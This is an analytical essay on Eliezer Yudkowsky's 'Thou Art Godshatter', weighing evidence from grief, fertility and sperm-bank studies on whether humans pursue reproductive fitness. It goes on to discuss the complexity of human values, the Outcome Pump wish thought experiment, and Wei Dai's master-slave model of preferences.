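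The creature would therefore have to be born with the knowledge, along with a library of strategies. It would believe from birth, for instance, that fatty food usually helps it reproduce. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible in principle. One great advantage over a taste for fat is that the creature would stop eating fatty food if it learned that the food no longer helped.

### Why people have desires instead

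Evolution didn't produce such a creature, he argues, because animals had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of our ancestors could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't work out that eating sugary food in the autumn will let it store fat, survive the winter, mate in the spring and have offspring in the summer. But if an apple tastes good, the animal only has to find out how to get more apples.

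The taste works because it comes right after the behaviour, so the animal can learn from it, and because it went along with having more descendants over many generations, so selection preserved it. The animal never knows that apples help. Animals that didn't care for sweet things left fewer young, and that selection took the place of reasoning. Yudkowsky thinks that rewards for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances, arguing persuasively, discovering important truths and having sex all evolved in this way.

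When some of our ancestors began to reason more generally, they already had all these rewards, and they used their reasoning to get more of them. Yudkowsky calls this a relatively simple hack, far simpler than building a fitness-maximizer from scratch. A human engineer who had just invented reasoning would have thrown out the old machinery, listed what it had learned about food and sex as facts, and made fitness the only goal. Selection can't do that because it changes an organism a little at a time, and each version has to survive and reproduce before there can be a next one. Yudkowsky compares the result to the human retina, which is built backward, with wiring in front of the cells that detect light. No engineer would have designed it that way, but evolution would have to rebuild the whole eye at once to turn it around.

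This is how, in his words, "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire". A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the one he means scores them only by reproductive success. He also says that evolution's criterion "did not successfully quine". A quine is a computer program that prints an exact copy of its own code, whereas evolution selected brains by a single criterion without copying that criterion into them.

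He thinks the more important cause is that evolution is "stupid in an absolute sense". The other is that early brains were too limited to use anything except short-term desires.

The essay cites no studies, and Yudkowsky asserts rather than shows that reasoning was a simple addition to the reward system. It is hard to doubt that reward learning came first, though, since animals that can't reason abstractly also learn from rewards. The claim about redesign follows almost entirely from the fact that selection has no foresight.

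Fourteen years later, a commenter suggested a reason Yudkowsky had missed. Working out how every action affects your descendants takes a lot of computation, so even a creature that cared only about fitness would need rough rules such as avoiding severe pain. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had more or less covered this by giving the creature a library of strategies. With such a library, it would probably spend most of its day much as we do, following rules without needing to think about them. But it could drop a rule that stopped working, while people generally can't drop the corresponding desire.

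### Sugar and contraception

Sugar is such a case. For most of human history, sweet food was scarce and full of energy, so people who liked it were better fed. An animal choosing among wild fruits could always take the sweetest with little harm. People can now make food sweeter than any fruit and eat it every day, until it damages their health. A fitness-maximizer that learned this would lose interest in candy, since it ate candy only because it believed that doing so increased its fitness. A person can learn the same facts and want candy as much as before, because liking sugar isn't a belief that facts can refute.

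Plentiful food weakened the link between the reward of sugar and reproduction, but people used contraception to cut the link between sex and reproduction deliberately. Selection had attached pleasure to sex rather than to conception, which was good enough as long as sex regularly led to conception. Once people understood how, they had the knowledge a fitness-maximizer would need, but they used it to keep the pleasure and have fewer children. This makes contraception the better of Yudkowsky's two examples, because ignorance can't explain it. Nobody can invent a contraceptive without knowing that sex causes pregnancy.

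Several commenters thought the contraception example was more complicated than this. One pointed out that sex bonds couples as well as producing children, and that human children need years of care, so sex without conception may still help a couple raise a family. That is a fair correction to the idea that all such sex does nothing for reproductive success, but it doesn't explain why couples who use contraception all their lives and never have children also enjoy sex.

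Another commenter imagined people who lived alone all year and met once a year on a beach to mate, and thought they would feel revulsion at condoms because using one would waste the year's only chance to conceive. Someone objected that this would happen only if contraceptives had been around while the feeling was evolving, and that a person put in that situation today wouldn't develop the revulsion. The first commenter answered that many people would have it by about the second generation, since nearly everyone alive would descend from people who hadn't used condoms. Both views are consistent with Yudkowsky's, because on both accounts people feel what selection has had time to give them, and selection has had little time to act on condom use.

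Yudkowsky is glad of the result. Being made of a thousand desires, he writes, "isn't always fun, but at least it's not boring". People still seek what selection once rewarded, whether or not it helps them reproduce. His examples are sex with birth control, Bach on a CD and chocolate, though he had made fun of the chocolateers nine years earlier. He asks what we would do with the billion galaxies in the night sky if we had only evolution's criterion, and whether we would want to fill them with maximally efficient replicators.

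### The two meanings compared

Apart from the title, the word godshatter appears only once in the essay, near the end. People find evolution's single criterion unsatisfying because they have evolved tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge. Yudkowsky admits that these tastes also came from "the blind idiot's godshatter", and asks, "So what?"

He never defines the word or mentions Vinge. In the comments, one reader explained, for those who hadn't read *A Fire Upon the Deep*, that godshatter is Vinge's term for a superintelligence ramming data and thought patterns into a human brain. Other readers already knew the novel, and one signed a joke about the Slow Zone as Pham. Someone else traced the other half of the title, "Thou art God", to Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*.

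The commenter's explanation is right about Vinge, but it doesn't help much with the essay, which doesn't involve anyone forcing something into someone else. Old One made its godshatter to destroy the Blight. Human desires accumulated over millions of years because the creatures that had them left more descendants, and nobody intended them to serve a purpose. Nobody sent a message that could be garbled, though Yudkowsky makes it sound that way when he says that evolution's focus on fitness "was not faithfully transmitted".

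The two ideas are closest in that the mind receiving the fragments is too small for the whole. Ravna tells Pham that a human brain can't store a Power, so Old One could leave only pieces of itself. Yudkowsky says that early brains could use only short-term desires, so they couldn't hold anything as abstract as inclusive fitness. This similarity may be why the word appealed to him.

Pham, however, had lived for decades before Old One put the godshatter in his head, and without it he would still be a Qeng Ho trader with a childhood on Canberra. When he distrusts Blueshell, he can ask whether the distrust is his own or Old One's, and the question has an answer even if he can't find it. The essay's title says that people are godshatter, and on Yudkowsky's account they can't separate themselves from their fragments as Pham can. If you took away someone's love of their children, their curiosity,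 and their liking for music, status and sugar, little of that person would be left to ask the question.

This makes "So what?" a better answer for us than it would be for Pham. He should worry about where his distrust came from, because it may serve Old One's plan at Blueshell's expense whether or not the evidence supports it. A person's liking for Bach serves no one's plan, but that doesn't show that it is a good taste. Yudkowsky, who doesn't claim to judge from outside human values, says that all this is well, "though I'm a human who says so".

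Another difference is that Pham's godshatter keeps Old One's aim intact. Its pieces fit into one plan, even though he can't see it. Human desires don't form a plan for having descendants. They often conflict, and they can lead people to have no children. If Old One had given Pham godshatter of Yudkowsky's kind, he might have recovered with a love of star charts and piloting but no interest in the Blight.

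Pham knows what he must do but not why. Similarly, people liked sweet things long before anyone could explain why. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had accounted for only part of this ignorance. The slowness of evolution explains why we aren't born knowing what our genes were selected for, but not why we are also unaware of much of what our own brains want. Pham has this second problem too, since he insists that the godshatter isn't affecting his judgment of the Riders when it probably is.

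Yudkowsky's meaning didn't replace Vinge's in science fiction. The *Godshatter* entry in Orion's Arm, a collaboratively written fictional universe, defines the word as the psychological fragmentation of a lesser mind after a greater one has partly incarnated in it. The symptoms include megalomania and paranoid delusions. In this definition the host shatters, whereas for both Vinge and Yudkowsky the god does.

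### Will selection produce fitness-maximizers anyway?

Most of the serious objections in the comments were about the future. James Miller asked whether descendants who cared only about spreading their genes, or their code, would eventually take over the galaxies that Yudkowsky hoped to fill with something better. If many kinds of beings can choose what to want, those that choose to multiply will outnumber the rest, and Miller couldn't see how any other outcome would be stable. Someone agreed that this was a problem and linked to an essay on it by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

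A reader who posted as "Unknown" thought selection was already starting to produce conscious fitness-maximizers. Some people want to have children, and selection only has to strengthen that desire. Giving up biology wouldn't prevent this and might speed it up, since anything that copies itself is subject to selection. Unknown expected the fitness-maximizers of the distant future to laugh at the idea that a random collection of desires was better than a single goal, and asked what would be wrong with such a future if it was wrong only from our point of view.

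In his reply, Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the forecast. A future humanity without art, fun or love horrifies him, and he accepts that nothing else in the universe would share the feeling. He calls morality "subjectively objective". It feels to him like an unalterable fact that love matters more than fitness, and he knows that this feeling is his own. He grants that the replicators might not mind such a future, "just as sociopaths don't mind killing", but promises to use all his intelligence to avoid it.

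This addresses Unknown's question about what would be wrong, but not Miller's about what will happen. If fitness-maximizers can outbreed everyone else, Yudkowsky's horror won't stop them. He had already allowed in the essay that a billion more years of natural selection might produce them, "if intelligence were foolish enough to allow the idiot god continued reign". So he is relying on intelligent beings to control natural selection before then. One commenter doubted that anyone could do this and expected that chance would always play some part.

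Unknown's argument also has a gap, because wanting children is different from wanting to spread your genes. Someone who longs for a baby may adopt, stop after two children, or refuse to have ten because each would get less attention. Selection could make this longing much stronger, and people would still be adaptation-executers. The same goes for another commenter's example, the Laestadians, a religious movement in which families of ten children are common. The commenter said that the future belongs to groups like this unless many of the children leave the faith. But the parents are following their religion, and nobody claimed that they were calculating their inclusive fitness.

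Yudkowsky's illustration is open to the same objection. He says that *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, shows a species that stayed biological too long and gradually turned into true fitness-maximizers. A commenter pointed out that the novel's aliens, the Moties, don't want to maximize anything. Their biology forces them to reproduce whether or not they think they should. The commenter preferred the example of Niven's solo novel *Protector*, about very intelligent beings whose main conscious motive is the reproductive success of their offspring.

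### Does evolution have a goal to lose?

A different objection was that Yudkowsky should not have spoken of evolution's goal. One commenter told Unknown that inclusive fitness is, strictly speaking, not the goal of anything, because goals belong to things with intentions and values, and neither evolution nor a gene has a mind. Yudkowsky agreed with the principle, writing in his reply to Unknown that goals "need minds to be goals in".

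Most of Yudkowsky's argument holds without his metaphor of evolution as a blind idiot god, because it doesn't require evolution to want anything. Gene variants became common when they led to more copies of themselves. Many of these variants gave animals drives for food, sex, status and much else, but hardly ever for copies of genes. People who reason about how to satisfy their drives will therefore sometimes do things that lead to fewer copies of their genes.

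The suggestion that people have strayed from a purpose they were supposed to serve does drop out. A commenter relied on it when comparing human desires to the rules in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue counted a knight as worth three pawns and valued control of the centre, because it couldn't calculate every game to the end. The commenter argued that our desires are similar shortcuts, that part of the brain's job is to reconstruct evolution's target from them, and that anyone whose brain hasn't done so should consider that it may be malfunctioning.

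But Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to win, and the rules of chess define winning. It would give up a knight to reach a forced checkmate. Nothing in a human being corresponds to that checkmate. As evidence, the commenter cites people who override their drives, for instance when they realize that high-calorie food is bad for them. But people who refuse a second slice of cake usually do it for their health or their looks, which are also ordinary desires, and very few do it to have more grandchildren.

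Stuart Armstrong instead drew a conclusion about ethics. He wrote that if people have far more wants than they realize, that would explain why formal moral systems either are hideously complicated or leave out important parts of our morality. Yudkowsky congratulated him on finding the essay's subtext. Readers reposted the essay as *[SEQ RERUN] Thou Art Godshatter*, using a summary that described it as an account of how human values came to be complex. A reader called Tiiba complained that Yudkowsky kept repeating himself about evolution, and asked for his ideas about AI. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't just blurt them out, and recommended four textbooks.

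Some years later a commenter asked why anyone shouldn't become a "pure reproductive consequentialist". This would mean donating to a sperm bank, avoiding sugar, ignoring the desire for sex unless you planned to have children or the desire became distracting, and turning to full altruism once you had no chance of having more children. The commenter called the idea slightly silly and didn't plan to live by it, but was surprised at how close it came to what people already do. Another reader was persuaded, but resolved to follow only the strategies that were fun, which excluded donating to a sperm bank.

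## Do people pursue reproduction or its fragments?

Yudkowsky's examples of candy and contraception make it plausible that people have no drive to spread their genes, but he chose them because they support the idea. Researchers who study grief and family size have come closer to testing it.

People who have children might be trying to spread their genes, knowingly or not. They might want children for the children's own sake. Or they might want sex, status and company, which used to lead to children and now often don't. The useful evidence comes from situations in which these motives would lead people to act differently. Yudkowsky's account allows for a desire for children, since *Thou Art Godshatter* lists love of our sons and daughters alongside the taste for sugar and fat. Only evidence that people have a general drive for reproductive fitness would count against it.

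### Grief for a child

In 1989 Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang asked Canadian adults to imagine that two children of different ages had died in a car accident, and to judge which death would cause a parent more grief. They used the answers to calculate a grief score for each of ten ages, from one day to fifty years. The scores rose until just before adolescence and then began to fall.

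The researchers compared this curve with reproductive value, the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. A newborn has a lower reproductive value than a twelve-year-old because the newborn may die before growing up, and a forty-year-old has a lower one because few fertile years remain. Reproductive value climbs steeply through childhood where many children die young, and much less in Canada, where nearly all survive. The grief scores correlated at 0.64 with reproductive value in Canada, but at 0.92 with reproductive value among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa.

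Yudkowsky admires the study in his essay *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, which quotes Robert Wright's summary of it. He argues that if parents cared about reproductive value, even subconsciously, their grief would have adjusted to Canadian conditions. Instead, it fits the conditions of foragers, whose lives were presumably more like those of our ancestors. He concludes that parents care about children for the children's own sake, and that reproductive value explains only why such parents exist.

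The study is weaker than he makes it sound. He gives the sample as 221 people and calls this pretty strong evidence, but a large sample only makes the ten grief scores more precise. The correlation still rests on ten pairs of points, and two curves that both rise through childhood and fall in adulthood will usually correlate strongly, whatever produced them. Attachment alone might produce a similar curve, because parents have known a ten-year-old much longer than a baby, and a thirty-year-old has usually left home.

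The Canadians were also judging what some other parent would feel. Yudkowsky accepts that asking real parents would have been better, but he defends using imagined grief because the thought of losing a child makes parents careful. That is a good reason to ask parents to imagine losing their own children, which the researchers didn't do.

Even if the !Kung curve is the better fit, it is evidence only against the idea that parents track reproductive value accurately. They could still have a hidden concern with it but misjudge it, for instance by greatly overestimating how likely babies now are to die. In practice, this is close to Yudkowsky's view, because a concern that never updates its estimates works much like a fixed feeling.

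In an earlier study of real grief, *When a Child Dies*, Littlefield and Rushton (1986) had 263 bereaved parents rate how intensely they and their immediate families grieved. Nesse (2005), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief*, takes the two studies together as evidence that, other things being equal, grief is greatest for someone at the age of peak reproductive value, which he puts at the age when people first have children. That age is some years later than the peak Wright describes in the Canadian scores, so the match between grief and reproductive value is looser than a correlation of 0.92 suggests.

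Nesse also reports that people grieve more the more genes they shared with the dead person. A drive for inclusive fitness would produce this pattern, but some of his other examples suggest that people respond to signs of kinship rather than to kinship itself. People grieve more for a twin than for another sibling. Identical twins are too rare for selection to have built a special response to losing one, so he thinks being a twin triggers the feelings that normally go with being related. Many people also grieved intensely for Princess Diana, whom they had never met and who could not have helped spread their genes.

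Selection may not have favoured grief itself. The psychologist John Archer argues that grief is too harmful to be useful in itself and is an unavoidable by-product of attachment. Nesse thinks Archer neglects the benefits. He imagines a mother whose child has just drowned. She gets her other children out of the water, warns people, and keeps her children away from the same danger afterward. Mothers who grieved less might live longer, but their children would be at greater risk.

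On either view, the mother is grieving for her child, not for lost copies of her genes. *Child mortality and parental grief* (2020), a theoretical review, points out that prolonged grief probably harmed the fitness of the people who felt it, and treats how common it is as a puzzle. It is certainly a puzzle if people are trying to maximize fitness, since they should stop grieving once it no longer helps their relatives. But people can be devastated by the death of a child they never planned to have, so grief can't show whether they have a drive to become parents.

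### Fewer children than fitness requires

Family size is better evidence on that point. People in rich societies could raise more children than their ancestors did, but most have fewer. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022) calls this pattern an evolutionary paradox. The Chilean women in its sample, all past childbearing age, had 2.67 children on average, and better-off women had fewer.

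The paradox would disappear if small families eventually produced at least as many descendants as large ones. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and if the children grow up richer, healthier and more attractive as partners, they might have enough children themselves to make up the difference. In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and found that the men did not have the number of children that would give them the most grandchildren. Men with small families had better-educated or wealthier children, but these children were no more likely to survive or to have large families, so the men ended up with fewer grandchildren.

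That study stopped at the men's children and left open the possibility of a benefit in later generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, object that Kaplan's team recruited opportunistically and included only men. Their own study followed 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to trace almost all of their descendants up to the end of 2009.

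People with at most one sibling had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more children, and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. They were also considerably more likely to go to university. Well-off families gained most from having few children. The effect persisted across generations but weakened. Original family size explained 2.0 percent of the variation in education among the cohort members, 1.1 percent among their children and 0.3 percent among their grandchildren.

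This advantage did not lead to more descendants. Children in large families died more often, but a small family brought no gain in survival, marriage or fertility beyond that generation. The cohort members had 1.7 children on average, and their number of grandchildren rose almost linearly with their number of children across the whole range. If there is a family size above which extra children reduce a person's long-term fitness, it is far above the size that people chose.

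To measure fitness across overlapping generations, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given that person's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member and summed the results. A grandchild who can expect two more children counts for two times a quarter, or one half. The total correlated at 0.84 with the cohort member's own number of children, so a count of children is a good guide to long-run fitness.

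This is strong evidence that having small families did not help people pass on more genes in the long run, at least in twentieth-century Sweden. The researchers couldn't assign family sizes at random, though, and couples who had six children may have been unusually healthy or unusually good at raising them. They also counted only direct descendants, whereas inclusive fitness includes help to other relatives. But it is hard to believe that most Swedes with small families were helping their relatives have enough extra children to satisfy Hamilton's rule.

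Ignorance can't explain these small families, just as it can't explain contraception. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would think of having another child, and the parents in this cohort lived in a country where nearly all children survived.

Kaplan explains small families by proposing that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to balance the number of their children against these goals, because wealth and status used to improve children's chances of surviving and reproducing. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue that modern economies have broken this link. Wages depend more on education, fewer children die, and money buys consumer goods, so people put off having children and have fewer of them. They produce and consume more wealth than is best for their fitness. This is very close to Yudkowsky's account of sugar, except that people pursue status instead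 of sweetness.

The Swedish results fit this theory, but they would look the same if people simply wanted children and were satisfied with two. A register can't distinguish a couple who always wanted a boy and a girl from a couple who wanted careers and had two children along the way.

Surveys of how many children people want give slightly more direct evidence of their motives. *What do men want*, which reviews such surveys from developing countries, reports that men and women usually agree on the ideal family size, and that when they disagree, the men more often want the larger family. Evolutionary researchers tend to interpret the disagreement as a difference in strategies for maximizing fitness. It is just as easy to explain if both sexes want children for their own sake, since women go through the pregnancies and might well want fewer of them. A drive to maximize fitness also doesn't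 easily explain a modest ideal, since someone with that drive would have no reason to be content with two or three children if a fourth was likely to survive and have a family.

### Selection in present populations

Natural selection continues despite falling birth rates, because some people still have more children than others. In research summarized by Goodman and colleagues, one of the most consistent findings is selection for having a first child earlier, in both traditional and modern populations. One study of American women also found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower systolic blood pressure. This selection occurs even though women don't have larger families in order to improve the cholesterol of later generations.

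Even having children early is not always a reproductive advantage. In the Swedish data, poorer families had more great-grandchildren by 2009 than richer ones, mostly because they had children younger. But if two families have the same number of children per generation, and too few to replace themselves, the one with younger parents dies out sooner.

*Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (2023) points out that the evidence on how cognitive ability relates to number of children is contradictory. One systematic review concluded that people of higher ability in modern Western societies have fewer children, and that this tendency grew stronger during the twentieth century. But Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 who scored higher in tests for military service had more children, while a study from Iceland found the opposite. The direction of the relationship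 seems to depend on the country, the period and perhaps the sex of the people studied.

Unknown, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, expected selection to strengthen people's desire for children. These studies don't measure that desire, so Unknown could still be right about the distant future.

### The behavioural ecologists' case

Evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides expect an old drive to misfire when the environment changes. Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people's behaviour varies with their circumstances, start from the working assumption that people act to maximize their fitness. They model the best behaviour in a given place and see how closely people match it.

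They have had some success. Among the Kipsigis of rural Kenya, men vary the bridewealth they pay for a wife in a way that fits such a model. Across a range of pre-industrial societies, men with more wealth or status have more children. There is also some evidence that people in traditional societies have about as many children as they can raise well enough to reproduce in turn. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland to follow women's children and grandchildren, and found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how those children fared. In such conditions, a woman with fewer births could sometimes do better reproductively than a woman with more, as the hopeful explanation of small modern families requires.

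Some of these patterns survive in rich countries. *Family and Fertility* analysed a long-running British household survey and found that mothers of a young child were more likely to have a second if they had more help from relatives and more contact with them. This held after the researchers adjusted for many social and economic differences, and it is what they expected if humans evolved to raise children cooperatively. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* (2022) found that Japanese men born between 1971 and 1975 who earned more were more likely to have children, and more likely to have at least three. Even in the Uppsala cohort, men born into better-off families had more children, largely because poorer men were more often childless.

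So status is still linked to having children in some places, and Yudkowsky's picture of drives that no longer serve reproduction is too simple. A man who works for a promotion because he likes status may still have more children as a result. In the same Japanese data, however, women with regular jobs were the least likely to have children. Such a job can make it harder for a woman to become a mother, but many women take one anyway.

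The behavioural ecologists have good evidence that people adjust their behaviour, but much weaker evidence of what they are adjusting for. If a grandmother offers to look after the baby, a second child becomes easier to raise. That is a reason to have another child both for a woman trying to spread her genes and for a woman who wants a second child because she loves the first. To separate these motives, researchers would need a case in which more help from relatives made children easier to raise without making another child any better for the woman's fitness, or the reverse. The British survey wasn't designed to find one.

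Most behavioural ecologists wouldn't mind this objection, since they need people only to act as if they were maximizing fitness. They are also cautious about how far that assumption goes. *Offspring* (2003), a volume on the biology and demography of fertility, quotes the anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado as saying that no current model that could adequately explain fertility in traditional societies had survived testing. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* says that behavioural ecologists have assumed people in industrial societies are unlikely to maximize fitness, because so many have few children or none. It suggests this may be partly why the field neglected such societies for so long, although the field has studied them much more in recent years.

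The two schools therefore disagree less about modern families than their starting points suggest. They differ mainly over how flexible evolved behaviour is. A desire for children that grows stronger when relatives are nearby and money is plentiful would fit what behavioural ecologists expect in many settings, and it would still be one of Yudkowsky's fragments. It would lead people to have large families in some conditions and small ones in others, even if they never cared about genes.

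### Sperm banks

Some commenters on *Thou Art Godshatter* thought Yudkowsky had underrated the wish to reproduce. One wondered whether humans were "designed" to have unwanted pregnancies. A later reader took up the idea and suggested that a subconscious desire for a baby might make people forget their contraception. This is hard to test, because people also forget many things they have no hidden wish to forget. The suggestion would be more convincing if people forgot their pills more often when a baby would have the best prospects.

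The same reader had a better argument. Sperm banks exist only because some people badly want a child, and not just sex. Using one involves no sex with the donor and usually a good deal of trouble and expense, so nobody can explain it as a side effect of a taste for sex.

This is a counterexample to the view that people only want the pleasures that used to produce children, but it doesn't show that they want to spread their genes. A woman who uses donor sperm passes on her own genes, so her choice fits either wanting a child or wanting to spread her genes. But a man who can't father children and raises a donor's child spends years and a great deal of money on someone who carries none of his genes, and so does a woman whose female partner bears the child. Their choices make sense if they want a child, but not if they want copies of their genes, unless the child somehow helps their other relatives.

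Sperm donors provide the best evidence against a drive for fitness. A man can father many children through a sperm bank without feeding, housing or even meeting them. If men cared about spreading their genes above all, they would compete to donate and pay for the chance, but many sperm banks have to pay the donors. Some rules limit how many families can use one man's sperm, but even a handful of children would increase his fitness for very little effort, and most men who could apply never do.

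## From fragmented desires to complex and fragile values

*Thou Art Godshatter* doesn't rule out that people pursue a single thing other than reproductive fitness, most obviously happiness. On that essay's account, our ancestors used their new powers of reasoning to get rewards they already enjoyed. Such creatures could have a thousand sources of pleasure and want only the pleasure. Within a month, Yudkowsky gave a further argument that people want many different things. His readers came to call the result the complexity of value, the claim that no simple principle captures everything humans care about. In 2009 he added that value is also fragile, so that losing a single component could ruin the future.

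### The discovery pill

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky said he would not take one. When Stock objected that the pill would be far more fun than research, Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take it.

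If he wanted discoveries only for the feeling, he should have preferred the pill. He concludes that he wants the discovery as well as the joy. The joy matters to him too, since he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. He lists art, science, love, freedom and friendship among his "terminal values", things he wants for their own sake and can't reduce to anything else. He grants that most of what people do makes them happier, but argues that this doesn't make happiness their only reason for doing it.

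Readers recognized in the pill the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users any experience they like while they float in a tank. Both thought experiments show what people want, at least when they imagine the choice, but the philosopher Toby Ord argued in the comments that this leaves open what is good for them. Someone with a brain malfunction might sincerely want to lose their friends, knowledge and happiness, and getting what they wanted would make their life worse. Ord didn't think that people aim only at happiness, but he found it plausible that only happiness makes a person's life go better. If so, you could refuse the pill and still be better off if somebody slipped it into your drink.

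One of his reasons was that people who ask themselves whether they would want something that brought no happiness at all usually answer no. He suspected that those who cite exceptions haven't really imagined the happiness gone. He also thought that nothing could improve a person's life without affecting their mental states. Finally, he objected that counting satisfied preferences instead of happiness would give married couples extra weight, because each partner also wants the other's life to go well.

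Yudkowsky replied that he regarded refusing to rewire his brain for fake discoveries as an important moral decision. He asked why he shouldn't simply answer "No" to someone who told him that happiness was all that was good for him. Ord said that neither side had scored a point, which seems fair. The pill example is good evidence that people care about more than happiness, which is all that complexity of value requires as a claim about psychology. The example doesn't refute hedonism as a theory of what makes a life go well, though hedonists then have to say that people care deeply about many things that don't matter in themselves.

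### A wish to save your mother

Two days later Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. You can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. If heads has a 99 percent chance of causing a reset and tails has a 1 percent chance, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in a hundred.

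Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are outside in a wheelchair. The pump can't process English, so you show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids futures in which anyone presses it, but a burning beam falls on you as you reach for the button. If you had ruled out explosions, your mother would have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

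You asked for distance, but you wanted her alive, unhurt, not too frightened and still in touch with her family. Yudkowsky then asks whether, to save her, you would accept the death of the family dog, of a convicted murderer or of two, or the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Much of the trouble in this story comes from how fires and buildings work. A device built to keep your mother alive and well would avoid both the explosion and the window, even if nobody listed them. The dog and the fugue are better evidence for complex values, because you can't learn from studying fires how much a dog's life should count against a mother's burns.

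Yudkowsky uses "complexity" to mean the length of the shortest complete description of something, which computer scientists call Kolmogorov complexity. Because a brain is finite, a finite description could cover every judgement a person would make, but he thinks it would be long. He added a note in May 2024 denying that he had predicted advanced AI would fail to understand human values. The essay is about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much information an AI's goals would have to contain, regardless of what the AI knew.

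Yudkowsky also uses a laboratory result to show how people overlook solutions they would hate. Some early biologists thought that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding. According to Yudkowsky, when experimenters selected for small populations, they got adults that ate the young, especially young females. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), couldn't find this in the paper Yudkowsky cites. In that paper, beetles selected for small populations ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the control group, and Carlsmith saw nothing about female larvae. The result may come from another paper, and the Outcome Pump thought experiment doesn't depend on it.

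### Many causes and one principle

Yudkowsky draws the inference from evolution most directly in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), which he wrote for people who think they have found a simple goal to give a superintelligence. He points out that a mother's love for her daughter isn't derived from some other value, and neither is a child's love for a parent or a woman's love for a man. If selection left us with a thousand separate desires, we shouldn't expect one short formula to reproduce them, any more than we should expect a large file to compress to ten bits.

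He has met people who propose complexity as the single goal. When he asks them about a mother's love, they answer that a superintelligence would see how complex the relationship is and encourage it. But a mind that wanted complexity would look for something more complex than a mother and her child. People who recommend complexity because it would protect parental love evidently value parental love already. To be consistent, they would have to say that mothers should love their daughters only as long as this makes the world more complex.

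That is a good test for a careless theory, but a consistent utilitarian can pass it. Ord could sincerely say that friendship is good only because it makes people happy.

Separate origins also don't guarantee separate values. A person might come to want money because of a poor childhood, a rich neighbour and an ambitious father, and still want only money. The observation about mothers is stronger evidence than the evolutionary history, because it concerns how people are motivated now. It would also hold if their motives had a different history. Shard theory, proposed in 2022, traces values to rewards during a person's lifetime, and in that account people still have many values.

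Reflection might simplify these values, though. One commenter recommended trying to compress your own morality into as few explicit principles as possible, then looking at where the short version failed. The commenter found that the original morality was often what needed to change. Yudkowsky's argument is about the values people start with, and doesn't settle how much of them people would keep after reflection.

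### Wei Dai's master and slave

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in these discussions, thought Yudkowsky had explained why human values aren't simple, but not why people's interests differ so much or change for no apparent reason. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Dai describes a toy agent with two parts. The master represents the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The slave represents the conscious mind and controls the agent's actions. The master rewards the slave with pleasure, punishes it with pain, and can also change what the slave wants.

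Suppose mathematics is a good route to status. The master gives the slave a passion for number theory, and the slave honestly says that it loves the subject for its own sake. Years later, the master finds a better route to status, and the slave suddenly decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and goes into politics. The model also explains why someone would refuse the discovery pill. People who spend their lives in artificial bliss have little chance of sex, status or power, so the master gives the slave an aversion to it. Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill, his best evidence that he values more than happiness, could therefore come from a master with four simple aims.

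Dai asks whose preferences we should satisfy if we want to help such an agent. For the agent as a whole, the master's aims seem to be the real ones and the slave's passions means to them. But only the slave is supposed to be conscious, which may make its wishes the only ones that matter morally. Those wishes keep changing, though, so the answer would depend on when we asked. Dai also considers a compromise between the two, which he attributes to Robin Hanson, but he isn't sure he understands the reason for it.

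One commenter doubted that the master could be so clever, arguing that torture wouldn't hurt if the master could adjust pain to suit its aims, and that it would be odd for anyone who wants status and sex to choose mathematics. Another reply, which a later commenter credits to Yudkowsky, describes people as "slaves with dead masters". On this view, the master was natural selection, and the influences it left are too stupid to plan against someone who resists them. This brings Yudkowsky's use of the word closer to Vinge's, since Pham also acts under the influence of a dead master. Dai objected that the master in the model stands for the unconscious mind, which is alive and responds to events.

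The two sides disagree about how well organized the unconscious mind is. If it is as orderly as Dai's master, complexity of value holds for the slave but not the master, and someone has to decide whose values count. A commenter imagined siding with the slave in a young boy, who would then be stuck forever with sweets, video games and the belief that girls are icky. Another replied that this would be good for the boy, and that from the point of view of their own younger self, growing up had been a disaster, close to death.

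### What boredom protects

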